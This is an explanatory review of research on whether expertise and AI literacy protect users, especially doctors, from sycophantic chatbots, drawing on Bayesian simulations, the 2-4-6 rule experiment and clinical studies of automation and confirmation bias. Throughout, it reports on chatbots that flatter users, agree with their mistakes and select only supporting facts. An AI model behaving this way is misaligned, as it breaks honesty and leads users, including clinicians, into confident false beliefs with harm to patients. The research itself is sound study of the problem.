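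Steingard discusses a review of 18 brain-imaging studies by the Treatment Advocacy Center, an American campaign group. Fifteen of the studies found differences between people with poor insight and comparison groups, but often in different parts of the brain. The Center concluded that brain damage causes poor insight, which should not be confused with ordinary denial. Steingard replies that a difference isn't necessarily damage, and that ordinary denial must involve the brain too. She contrasts these subtle differences with the obvious damage in stroke patients, which she says is always in the right parietal lobe. She overstates how uniform the stroke cases are, since Hulbig lists several other regions, but her criticism of the psychosis studies is reasonable.

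The danger is that a patient can no longer contest a diagnosis, because agreeing confirms it and her psychiatrist can record disagreement as a symptom. The psychiatrist then learns nothing from her answer, just as the patient would learn nothing from the agreement of a chatbot that would agree whether she was right or wrong. A prominent specialist may have failed to recognise a real illness in one reader who commented on Steingard's essay. The reader described suffering severe withdrawal from an antidepressant and being told by the specialist that this was a delusion.

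In reply, Pia, Amador and colleagues (2026) treat anosognosia as a broad category that covers stroke, dementia, schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and anorexia in *Anosognosia in neurological and psychiatric disorders*. They accept that no single mechanism explains them all, so their case does not depend on finding the same damage in every patient. Changes in insight during treatment also support their case, because an ordinary difference of opinion would have no obvious reason to follow the course of an illness. *Changes in insight and outcome over the early course of first-episode psychosis* reports that, after four weeks of a trial, the 249 patients in remission scored 5.5 on average for insight, compared with 4.4 for the 122 who were not. Insight also tended to be better in patients who were less severely ill (a correlation of −0.44).

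This reply is persuasive but not decisive. A clinician may judge a patient to be more ill because he argues, and a patient may agree with the diagnosis in order to go home sooner. Either would produce the same correlation. The term is therefore best justified when there is evidence of the illness that does not depend on the patient's opinion of the diagnosis. A doctor who rejects a diagnosis of dementia and then does well on a memory test has a good argument. If she cannot remember taking the test, her objection should count for much less, however much she knows about dementia.

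## Does knowing that chatbots flatter protect the user?

Knowing how chatbots behave may also protect a doctor whose judgement is intact. If she has read that training can reward agreeable answers, she may give less weight to a chatbot's approval of her reasoning. Such AI literacy would be easy to spread, because anyone could learn it from a warning label or a short course.

The evidence on whether knowing that chatbots flatter protects users consists of a mathematical model and a handful of experiments, mostly on students and members of the public. None of the experiments compared users who were warned about sycophancy with users who weren't, or experts with novices. They therefore provide little direct evidence about the doctor, but they do show what a user would have to do with the knowledge for it to help.

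### A simulated conversation

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who reasons perfectly. She wants to settle one yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe, and talks to a chatbot in rounds. She starts each round by voicing an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 80% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she has an 80% chance of saying so. The chatbot looks up two facts and tells her one of them. She then updates her belief using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

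Each fact points to the true answer with probability 3/5 and to the false one with probability 2/5. An impartial chatbot picks one of its two facts at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic reply supports whatever the user has just said, true or false. The sycophancy rate is the probability that a reply is sycophantic. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate of 50% to 70% for leading AI models, which they treat as a rough guide.

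They tested two kinds of sycophantic chatbot. One makes up facts, so it can always produce a supporting one. The other reports only real facts, and can only choose the more supportive of the two it has found. They also tested two kinds of user. A naive user assumes that the chatbot is impartial. An informed user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, but has to estimate how often the chatbot is sycophantic from its replies as the conversation goes on.

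For each sycophancy rate, the team ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds, with the user starting out 50% sure of the false answer. They counted how often she became at least 99% sure of it. Such a conversation is an extreme case of a delusional spiral, in which the user's and chatbot's messages reinforce each other until the user is confident of something false.

With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened. When a naive user talked to a fabricating chatbot, it happened more often as the sycophancy rate rose, reaching half of all conversations when every reply was sycophantic. At that point the replies contain no information about the world, and the user becomes sure of whichever answer she voiced first. Restricting the chatbot to true facts and telling the user that it might be sycophantic each lowered the risk, but neither removed it.

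Informed users were at greater risk with a fabricating chatbot than with an impartial one when the sycophancy rate was between 10% and 50%. Above that, the risk fell because so much agreement revealed the sycophancy. With a truthful but selective chatbot, the risk kept rising with the sycophancy rate. Chandra and colleagues suspect that the selective chatbot misled informed users more often than the fabricating one did because selection is harder to detect.

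The probabilities make their explanation plausible. When a user voices the false belief, a sycophantic reply from a fabricating chatbot always supports it. A sycophantic reply from a truthful chatbot can support it only if at least one of the chatbot's two facts does, which happens 64% of the time. An impartial chatbot would support it 40% of the time by chance, so a user needs a longer conversation to detect sycophancy in the truthful chatbot than in the fabricating one. But this difference depends partly on the truthful chatbot having only two facts. With five to choose from, it could find a supporting one 92% of the time, and its bias would be easier to spot. A real chatbot can draw on far more than five facts about thyroid disease.

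Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user to a judge who knows that a prosecutor is choosing which evidence to gather. In a well-known result from economics, the prosecutor can still win more convictions than he would otherwise, because the judge has no better evidence to rely on.

However, the remaining risk for an informed user is small. If a perfect reasoner understands the chatbot, she is well calibrated, so only about 1% of the things she becomes 99% sure of are false. If she starts at even odds, her chance of becoming 99% sure of the false answer, averaged over all the sycophancy rates she considered possible, is at most about 1%. On small risks in general, Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has written that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. That is a good reason for a company to care about the remaining risk, but in the simulation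 a warning gives users most of the protection it could.

A real person may not be able to use the warning as well as the simulated user does. The simulated user knows the chatbot's exact strategy and remembers how often its replies matched her opinions. After every message, she revises her estimate of its honesty and her answer to the question together. A doctor who has read an article about sycophancy knows only that the chatbot may be biased.

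### The importance of the starting belief

The simulation does not include domain expertise, but the user's starting belief could represent it. For a naive user, for example, each message supporting the false belief multiplies her odds on it by 1.5, because a supporting fact is 1.5 times as likely if the belief is true as if it is false (3/5 divided by 2/5). Each opposing message divides her odds by 1.5. To be 99% sure of the false belief, she needs odds of 99 to 1.

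The table illustrates this for three starting beliefs, using the paper's probabilities. The paper does not report these results itself. The middle column shows how many more supporting than opposing messages the user needs. The last column assumes a chatbot that fabricates, a sycophancy rate of 60% and a conversation with no time limit.

| Starting confidence in the false belief | Net supporting messages needed to reach 99% | Chance of ever reaching 99% |
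|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.01% |
| 50% | 12 | 36% |
| 80% | 8 | 89% |

The chances differ far more than the message counts do because the user keeps telling the chatbot what she believes. Someone who starts out 5% confident in the false belief voices the true one in most rounds, so the chatbot mostly supports the truth and soon makes her surer of it. Someone who starts at 80% mostly hears support for the false belief, because that is what she usually voices. At this sycophancy rate, once her confidence in the false belief is above about 57%, the next message is more likely than not to raise it further.

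Expertise therefore helps mainly when the expert's initial belief is right, as it usually is within their field. But a doctor who is already 80% sure of a wrong diagnosis, perhaps because of her training, is in more danger than a layperson with no opinion, who starts at 50%.

### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated user learns only from the chatbot, whereas an expert can also order a test, ask a colleague or look something up. A normal result on the invented blood test from earlier, which is right 95% of the time, would divide the doctor's odds on her diagnosis by 19 and cancel about seven supporting messages. If the chatbot had made her 99% sure, the result would lower her confidence to 84%. That is still too high, but a second independent check could bring her most of the way back.

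Koch (2026) makes a similar proposal in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of research on AI and self-assessment. He argues that people who use AI tend to judge their own ability by the polish of the output, and that domain expertise, outside feedback and deliberate reflection should limit this by giving them something else to judge it by. He has not tested the idea, but he describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI system expressed, even after they stopped using it. Feedback during the task weakened this effect but did not eliminate it.

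The simulated user also has no preference about whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and she never avoids a question for fear of the answer. But a doctor who dreads a diagnosis of depression may put off the blood test for another week. Her access to independent evidence protects her only if she uses it, and a chatbot that makes her feel sure gives her less reason to check.

### Selected truths and real people

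In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths tested how selective evidence affects real people by having 557 participants play a guessing game with a chatbot. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. A typical wrong guess is that the numbers go up by two. Over three rounds, participants stated their guess, rated how likely it was to be right, and received another sequence from the chatbot.

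The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences. If someone in the first group guessed that the numbers go up by two, the chatbot might offer 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the true rule. In the second group, it might offer 2-8-14, which fits the true rule but shows that the guess is wrong. A third group received even numbers from a random list, and a fourth talked to ordinary GPT-5.1 with no instructions about which sequences to choose. The table shows how many people in each group found the rule and how their confidence changed between the first and third rounds, on a scale from 0 to 100.

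| Sequences offered | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chosen by ordinary GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot found the rule a fifth as often as people who saw random sequences, and ended up slightly more confident. Another group, whose chatbot had instructions to make them feel intelligent and correct, found it 11.8% of the time. The sequence 8-10-12 fits the rule, so a participant who checked it for errors would have found none. Participants could correct their mistake only by considering what the chatbot had not shown them.

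Batista and Griffiths also give a mathematical argument for why confidence can rise without any progress toward the truth. Suppose many perfect reasoners each pick a guess and receive examples that fit it. Averaged across the group, their beliefs don't move, because the examples depend on the guesses and not on the truth. But each person keeps seeing examples that fit her own guess, so she becomes steadily surer of it. The argument applies even to people who are neither lazy nor biased, as long as they assume the chatbot chose its examples without regard to what they had said.

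A warning could correct that assumption, but Batista and Griffiths did not test one. They also had no group that worked without a chatbot, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary GPT-5.1 left people worse off than no help. In the random group, 16% of people dropped out before giving a final rating, compared with 2% of those whose sequences fitted their guess, which could have distorted the difference in confidence. People have little reason to defend a guess about three numbers, so the effect on a belief they care about could be larger or smaller.

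### Whether users notice flattery

Users can discount flattery only if they notice it, or at least suspect it at the right moment. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 Canadian undergraduates two faulty machine-learning programs to repair, each with help from a different chatbot. Both chatbots received the same information about the student's likely misconceptions. One had instructions to affirm the student's beliefs even when they were wrong. The other had no such instructions and usually corrected the misconceptions.

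Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, which was not distinguishable from no improvement. Yet they rated the two chatbots as about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. When the researchers asked what differences they had noticed, only seven students described anything like sycophancy. Five named other differences, such as the formatting or the depth of the explanations, and 12 named none.

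Half of the 24 students already knew of the problem from everyday life, and recalled in the interviews that chatbots had contradicted themselves to keep agreeing. Matching the participant numbers that Bo and colleagues give for each answer shows that four of these 12 had recognised sycophancy in the experiment, as had three of the other 12. These groups are far too small to rule out a benefit from knowing about flattery, but they show that someone can know about it in general and miss it in a particular conversation.

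One student said that agreement made them take a chatbot's answers "with a grain of salt" and that they would rather it were rude. But the same student blamed their poor result with the sycophantic chatbot on asking it bad questions. Other students gave similar explanations. This mistake is easy to make because a sycophantic reply follows from what the user said. A student who asks about the wrong fault gets a helpful-looking answer about that fault, so it seems natural to blame the question.

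Bo and colleagues also tested whether knowledge of machine learning or frequency of chatbot use predicted which students noticed, and found no significant relationship for either. This is very weak evidence about expertise. Only seven of the 24 participants noticed, so the study could have detected only a very large effect. All of the students were also novices, so they differed little in how much they knew. One of them remarked that wrong information is easy to identify for someone who knows the field well, and the experiment doesn't contradict this.

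The study's chatbots also differed from each other more than most real chatbots do. The researchers had written the answers into a hidden system that identified each student's misconceptions, which made the correcting chatbot unusually good at correcting them. They also encouraged students to state their theories when asking for help, which gave the sycophantic chatbot more to agree with. In ordinary use, the performance gap would probably be smaller, but the sycophancy would also be subtler and perhaps even harder to notice.

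Noticing flattery does not always protect the user, either. Chandra and colleagues cite several studies in which some people who detected a chatbot's sycophancy became more sceptical, while others accepted or even liked it. One participant described a chatbot as "manipulating you, just not in a bad way". The simulated user cares only about getting the answer right, so she would never respond this way. Real people also want encouragement, and may enjoy praise even when they know it is automatic.

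Users can also distrust a chatbot when it is right. One student in Bo's experiment believed that a program could not be overfitting (learning the quirks of its training data) because it used only six features. The correcting chatbot told the student directly that this was wrong, but the student ignored the advice and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability. A user who has learned to distrust chatbots could dismiss their corrections as errors while still believing their compliments.

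### AI literacy and self-assessment

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) tested the expectation that users with good AI literacy are better at judging how well they are doing with a chatbot's help. They had 246 Americans use ChatGPT to answer 20 logic questions from the admission test for American law schools. On average, participants answered 13.0 questions correctly but thought they had answered 16.5 correctly.

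Participants also rated their own AI literacy. Those who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores by more, as did those in a second experiment. The correlation was about 0.2 in both, so claimed technical understanding accounted for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. People who claimed more of it did not score higher. Participants who rated themselves better at critically appraising AI, which is closer to knowing about sycophancy, did not assess their own performance more accurately in either experiment.

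These results don't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that they measured literacy by self-report, and someone who exaggerates her understanding of AI will probably exaggerate her test score too. It's also unclear whether using the chatbot caused the overestimation. In the second experiment, which had 452 participants, people who worked without ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.9 points, compared with 3.8 among people who used it.

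ChatGPT also had little opportunity to flatter participants, since most had no prior view about the answers. Many copied each question into ChatGPT and accepted its answer, and 59% described relying on it heavily. In *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an article from the Finnish research institute HIIT, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people use these systems well. His suggestion goes beyond the results but fits them, since a user can know how a language model predicts the next word without knowing which of her 20 answers to check.

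People who use AI do not always overestimate their own performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants slightly underestimated how many questions they would get right on a final test, whether or not they had used an AI assistant. Some received feedback meant to help them monitor their own thinking, but it did not make their predictions significantly more accurate.

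AI literacy looks more helpful when it is tested than when people rate their own. The Debrief's *AI Literacy* describes an exam that researchers at Monash University in Australia developed to measure how well students understand and use generative AI. Nearly all of the students claimed some proficiency with chatbots, but only those with high exam scores could complete tasks that involved analysing complex data with AI support. The high scorers may have been more able students in general, so the result doesn't prove that AI literacy made the difference. It does suggest that a company should not relax its safeguards because a user says she understands AI.

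### Teaching people to check

The best evidence that AI literacy can help comes from a French middle school. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and why their fluent answers can be wrong. The pupils also practised predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, trying it, judging the result and revising the prompt if necessary.

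Two days later, 116 pupils used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Of these pupils, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information. Pupils from the workshop accepted 52% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 67% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the other group. The workshop pupils were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final answers were modestly better.

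This is encouraging, especially for such a short course, but the researchers assigned whole classes by school timetable instead of assigning pupils at random. They also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. Nobody knows whether the benefit lasted beyond two days.

Clerc and colleagues did not measure whether pupils could detect sycophancy, and the skill they taught may not carry over to detecting it. An incomplete prompt tends to produce a vague answer, and a pupil can see that it does not solve the problem. A sycophantic answer to the doctor would be specific, relevant and satisfying, so she would need to practise a different check, such as asking the chatbot to argue for another diagnosis before she tells it her own.

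The workshop suggests why general knowledge did so little for Bo's students. The pupils had practised checking answers at a particular point in the conversation, so they did not have to become suspicious first. Starting to check may be the hard part, just as the numerate people could recognise a good argument against their own view but rarely thought of one unprompted. A fixed habit would help with that, and doctors already rely on such habits when they work through a list of alternative diagnoses.

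### Allowing for flattery without spotting it

Users might also learn from experience to discount a chatbot's agreement, as people do with a friend who likes every film. Conlon and Schwardmann use this to explain why sycophantic advice did not push people's views further apart in their experiment. On tasks with a correct answer, people who used the ordinary chatbot were 0.12 standard deviations more accurate than people who used no chatbot.

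Two findings support this idea. People who used AI tools at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings after talking to the chatbot than less frequent users did. In Bo's experiment, sycophancy lowered the accuracy of students' beliefs, weighted by their confidence, by about 22 points on a scale from −100 to 100 among lighter chatbot users, but most of this effect disappeared among heavier users. Heavier users were no more likely to recognise the sycophancy when asked about it. However, neither team assigned people to use chatbots more or less often, so frequent users may differ in other ways that protect them.

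Discounting works best if the user pays more attention to disagreement. In the earlier example, the chatbot's agreement raised the doctor's confidence only from 50% to 53%. But it disagrees with her 10% of the time when she is right and 20% when she is wrong, so an objection should lower her confidence from 50% to 33%. If the replies were independent, one objection would offset almost six agreements. A doctor who understood this would take any hesitation from the chatbot seriously and give its praise almost no weight.

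To discount flattery by the right amount, though, a user has to know how sycophantic her chatbot is. Conlon and Schwardmann's extra-flattering chatbot did less to bring people together, as we would expect if they were still discounting by their usual amount. Participants also rated that version as less useful and less enjoyable, whereas people in experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Rathje and colleagues preferred the chatbots that validated them. People may mind flattery less when the subject is their own conduct or politics than when they are choosing how to invest a few dollars.

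Frequent users probably learn a chatbot's slant by asking questions whose answers they later discover, such as whether a piece of code runs. The doctor may have learned it from questions about her patients, whose test results come back regardless of how the chatbot answers. But the chatbot may agree more readily when she describes symptoms as her own, and she will not find out unless she takes the test.

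## Do experts notice when an AI system is wrong or agrees with their mistake?

An expert might not need to watch for flattery if she can judge each answer on its merits. Researchers have tested this by giving professionals AI advice about cases in their own field, some of it deliberately wrong. These experiments are closer to the thyroid example than those on students or the general public. But the doctors in them were assessing strangers, and the researchers usually fixed the advice in advance, so it could not shift towards the doctor's existing opinion.

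A wrong answer from an AI system can contradict a doctor who is right, or agree with a doctor who is also wrong. Rikard Rosenbacke (2025), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration*, calls these false conflict and false confirmation. In a false conflict, the disagreement warns the doctor that there is a mistake, but she gets no warning in a false confirmation, which a sycophantic chatbot tends to create. Experiments that plant errors in the AI's advice mostly test false conflict, because a competent doctor would usually have got the case right on her own.

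### Wrong advice that contradicts the expert

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial of automation bias, which means following a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, including practice in evaluating a model's output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and the usual medical references. For half of the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes the errors as clinically significant and reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted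 the chatbot.

Physicians who received sound recommendations scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some faulty ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The faulty recommendations also lowered the share of cases in which the physician's leading diagnosis was correct, from 90.5% to 76.1%. These averages probably understate the harm a wrong recommendation does, because three of the six recommendations in the faulty group were sound. If performance on those three cases was unaffected, the gap in the cases with planted errors would be about 28 points.

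The trial shows that trained physicians who are free to ignore a chatbot can still be misled by it. It doesn't show whether their training or expertise reduced the damage, because it had no untrained group or novices. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so part of the gap may come from correct advice helping the other physicians. The scores don't distinguish a physician who abandoned the right diagnosis from one who would never have found it.

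In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) did record what participants thought before they saw the advice. They asked 223 dermatologists, with an average of 15 years' experience, to classify each of 24 sets of skin images as benign or malignant, first on their own and then again after seeing the AI's answer. When the dermatologists were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 487 of 569 cases (85.6%). When they were wrong at first and the AI was right, they accepted the correction in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%).

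The dermatologists therefore gained 139 correct answers and lost 82 because of the AI, a net gain of 57 in about 5,350 decisions. This matches the one-percentage-point improvement that Küper and colleagues report.

The 85.6% seems to reflect mostly the dermatologists' general reluctance to change their minds, rather than skill at detecting the AI's errors. Dermatologists with that skill would also have changed their answers when the AI was right, but these dermatologists mostly kept their answers either way. They deferred to the AI in 14% of disagreements when it was wrong and in 10% when it was right. The two percentages come from different images, and the ones that fooled the dermatologists may have been especially deceptive. Over all their decisions, the dermatologists still relied slightly more on correct advice than on incorrect advice.

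Other physicians have shown a similar reluctance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed invented patients with or without a language model. Physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, but the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have rejected good advice, and others may have prompted the model poorly. Current models are much stronger, so ignoring them probably does more harm now. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* draws the conclusion in its title from an experiment with radiologists and novices.

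Other professionals defer more to AI systems. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) showed 59 nurses and 9 physicians an AI system's diagnosis and recommendation for each of 21 invented patients. Eleven of the recommendations were wrong. Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones.

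Their trust ratings reflected the AI's accuracy better than their decisions did. They rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than right ones on a seven-point scale, so they apparently sensed something was wrong but often accepted the advice anyway. They did this even though they learned after every case whether the AI had been right, and lost points for each bad decision.

Most of these participants were nurses, who do not usually make diagnoses alone, so they may have been working outside their field. The procedure may also explain part of the contrast with the dermatologists. Küper's participants had to answer before they saw the AI's answer, whereas Choudhury's saw the AI's recommendation with the case and only had to accept or reject it. Someone who has already given an answer has a reason to defend it, which helps when the answer is right.

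### Where experts did better than novices

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of AI advice, each with at least 30 health professionals. Researchers had examined expertise more often than any other factor, but its effects were uneven.

| Finding in the studies reviewed by Jackson and colleagues | Number of studies |
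|---|---|
| AI improved performance about equally for experts and non-experts | 9 |
| AI improved non-experts' performance more | 6 |
| AI improved experts' performance more | 2 |
| Experts followed AI advice less often than non-experts | 5 |
| No clear link between expertise and following AI advice | 5 |

These counts don't necessarily show that experts are better at spotting bad advice. Experts may gain less from AI because they make fewer mistakes to begin with, and they may follow its advice less often for the same reason as Küper's dermatologists. Jackson and colleagues list only two studies that reported the most important finding, that experts reject wrong advice in particular. The studies also defined experts differently, sometimes by years of experience and sometimes by level of training.

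Some individual experiments do show a clear advantage for experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists were both correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones were correct 20% of the time and the very experienced ones 46%. Experience helped a lot, but the very experienced radiologists still got most of those mammograms wrong.

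*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with 20 radiology residents, found that training had a similar effect. Residents with more training had about a tenth the odds of automation bias, though with so few participants the true difference could be much smaller.

The advantage may depend on expertise in the exact task, not just a medical degree. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* reports that physicians in internal and emergency medicine over-relied on advice more often than physicians with greater expertise in the task. An orthopaedic surgeon who asks a chatbot about her thyroid may be closer to the less specialised group, even though she would truthfully tell it that she is a doctor.

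Non-experts sometimes do well by deferring to AI. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, laypeople who judged whether moles were cancerous became more accurate with an AI system that gave explanations, largely because they tended to accept its answers. Deferring is sensible when the AI is usually right, but it gives them no protection when the AI is wrong. The clinicians in the same research listed possible diagnoses for skin conditions, so their results are not directly comparable with those of the laypeople.

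However, Rikard Rosenbacke and two colleagues reanalysed 4,512 melanoma diagnoses by 109 clinicians and found that AI advice helped the clinicians correct some mistakes but also led them to abandon correct diagnoses, which cancelled most of the benefit. This problem was worse among the most experienced clinicians. This may be partly because they had more correct diagnoses to lose. Wrong AI advice will contradict a correct diagnosis more often for someone who is right 90% of the time than for someone who is right 60% of the time, so the first person will abandon more correct diagnoses even if both give way at the same rate.

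On balance, specialists seem to resist wrong advice better than novices, but the size of the advantage varies too much to rely on. Fluent explanations, which chatbots normally give without being asked, may reduce it. Jackson and colleagues found three studies in which clinicians accepted wrong recommendations more often when the AI system explained its reasoning, although explanations improved overall performance in several other studies.

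### Agreement with the expert's mistake

Rikard Rosenbacke ran an experiment with 11 physicians, who made 330 diagnoses of recurrent ear infections in children. They diagnosed each child first without help, then with an AI system's answer, and finally with an explanation of that answer. He looked for false confirmations, in which the AI agrees with a physician's wrong diagnosis, and these accounted for more than two-thirds of all the errors. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) reports that almost none of these physicians changed a wrong diagnosis once the AI had confirmed it. Rosenbacke interviewed them as they made their decisions and concluded that they appeared to trust the AI blindly when it agreed with them.

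The experiment shows that medical knowledge rarely led the physicians to overturn a wrong diagnosis that the AI shared. It doesn't show that the AI caused two-thirds of the errors, because the physicians had already made these mistakes before they saw its answer, and people who face the same question twice tend to repeat their answer. To measure the harm done by agreement, researchers would need a comparison group who reconsidered their diagnoses without any advice. The two-thirds figure also depends on how often the AI and the physicians misdiagnosed the same children.

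Greater skill may not help much either. Victor Rosenbacke's bachelor's thesis at Lund University, *Why Better Information Does Not Ensure Better Decisions* (2026), analysed 4,905 decisions by dermatologists. They often changed their answers when the AI disagreed with them and rarely when it agreed, whether or not the AI was right. He divided them into four groups by diagnostic performance, and none reliably caught mistakes the AI had agreed with. The best performers benefited more than the others when the AI correctly contradicted them. The thesis uses the same framework as Rikard Rosenbacke's, so it isn't a fully independent test.

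His result makes sense because the few mistakes a good dermatologist makes are on images that were too hard for her. Looking again with the same skill and no new information is unlikely to reveal them. Experts therefore benefit mainly from making fewer mistakes that an AI system could confirm, not from being better at noticing when it confirms one.

Agreement can also change how much experts rely on an AI system and how sure they feel. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology professionals, just over half of whom had more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the participants saw the same images with estimates from a real AI model, which was accurate on about half of the images.

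The researchers then compared two sets of cases in which the experts' original and final estimates were both wrong. In one set, the AI's estimate was within 15 percentage points of the expert's and wrong in the same direction. In the other, it was further away. The table shows how much each estimate influenced the final answer, according to a statistical model, and how confident the experts were on a five-point scale.

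| Result reported by Rosbach and colleagues | AI close to the expert's mistake | AI further away |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Weight of the expert's own original estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Average confidence | 3.87 | 3.24 |

Experts gave the AI more weight when it made the same mistake they had, and felt surer of the result. Rosbach and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only 78 cases in which the AI made the same mistake. It is also hard to tell statistically which of two estimates a person was following when the two are close together. The higher confidence could partly reflect clearer images, on which people are more likely to feel sure and to give an answer close to the AI's.

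The comparison also left out every case in which an expert ended up with an accurate estimate, so it can't show how often experts noticed and corrected the shared mistake. It also can't show whether novices would have done worse, because everyone in the experiment was a professional.

The experts worked through half of the images with a ten-second timer. This time pressure made them rely more on the AI but slightly weakened their preference for advice that matched their own view. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that hurried experts accept whatever the AI recommends, while those with more time can consider whether they agree with it. If so, more time would protect experts from automation bias but not from confirmation bias.

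*Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found the same preference for agreement among mental health professionals and psychology students. Participants assessed descriptions of patients and received recommendations from a mock AI system. They trusted and accepted the recommendations more when these matched their own diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were also more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their professional judgement.

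That scepticism is reasonable if their judgement is usually right, and Bashkirova and Krpan note that it could help practitioners correct a faulty AI system. But participants rated their own expertise, and physicians often rate their own competence inaccurately. An overconfident psychologist would be just as sceptical as a skilled one, despite having more to learn from an AI system that disagrees.

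Rosbach and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians deciding whether to admit cancer patients with Covid-19 used the AI's explanations to justify decisions they had already made, but did not change their minds when the explanations contradicted them. They also describe a study in which teachers were reluctant to accept recommendations that conflicted with their beliefs about their students. The second result suggests that the tendency isn't confined to medicine, though its strength may differ among lawyers, programmers and scientists, who have different ways to check an answer.

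### What sticking to one's own view costs

A tendency to keep one's own answer could explain both halves of this evidence. An expert with this habit will reject most bad advice, which looks like protection, but she will also reject most good advice and leave her own mistakes uncorrected. If the AI agrees with one of these mistakes, she has another reason to keep it.

How much this matters depends on how often the AI agrees with her. Suppose a doctor answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. She compares her answers with those of an independent AI system, which also gets 80% right and makes its mistakes on unrelated questions. She then tries a sycophantic chatbot that, as in the earlier example, agrees with her 90% of the time when she is right and 80% of the time when she is wrong. (These numbers are invented.)

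| Situation | Independent AI | Sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right, AI agrees | 64 | 72 |
| Doctor right, AI disagrees (false conflict) | 16 | 8 |
| Doctor wrong, AI disagrees | 16 | 4 |
| Doctor wrong, AI agrees (false confirmation) | 4 | 16 |

The chatbot creates half as many false conflicts as the independent AI and four times as many false confirmations. The doctor's independence helps her most in false conflicts, which are now rarer. If she accepted corrections as rarely as Küper's dermatologists did, she would fix one or two of her 20 mistakes with the independent AI and probably none with the chatbot. Even if she accepted every correction, 16 mistakes would remain with the chatbot, compared with four with the independent AI.

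Agreement from the independent AI is also stronger evidence that she is right. She is right 94% of the time when it agrees with her, compared with 82% when the chatbot agrees and 80% on her own. Some of the experts' extra confidence in Rosbach's experiment was therefore probably justified, because the AI made its estimates without seeing theirs. Clinicians used to such diagnostic software may wrongly feel just as confident when a chatbot agrees with them after reading their opinion. None of these experiments required participants to distinguish between the two kinds of agreement.

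The distinction also matters for second opinions. Rosenbacke, Melhus and Mckee (2025) discuss Kempt and Nagel's proposal that an AI system could provide a physician's second opinion unless its conclusion differs greatly from hers. Two other ethicists, Jongsma and Sand, want a second human opinion whether or not the AI agrees. A doctor who consulted a colleague only when the AI disagreed with her would not consult anyone about the thyroid diagnosis that her chatbot agreed with. In the invented example, such a doctor would take 16 of her 20 mistakes to a colleague if she used the independent AI, but only four if she used the chatbot.

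### Learning from what happens next

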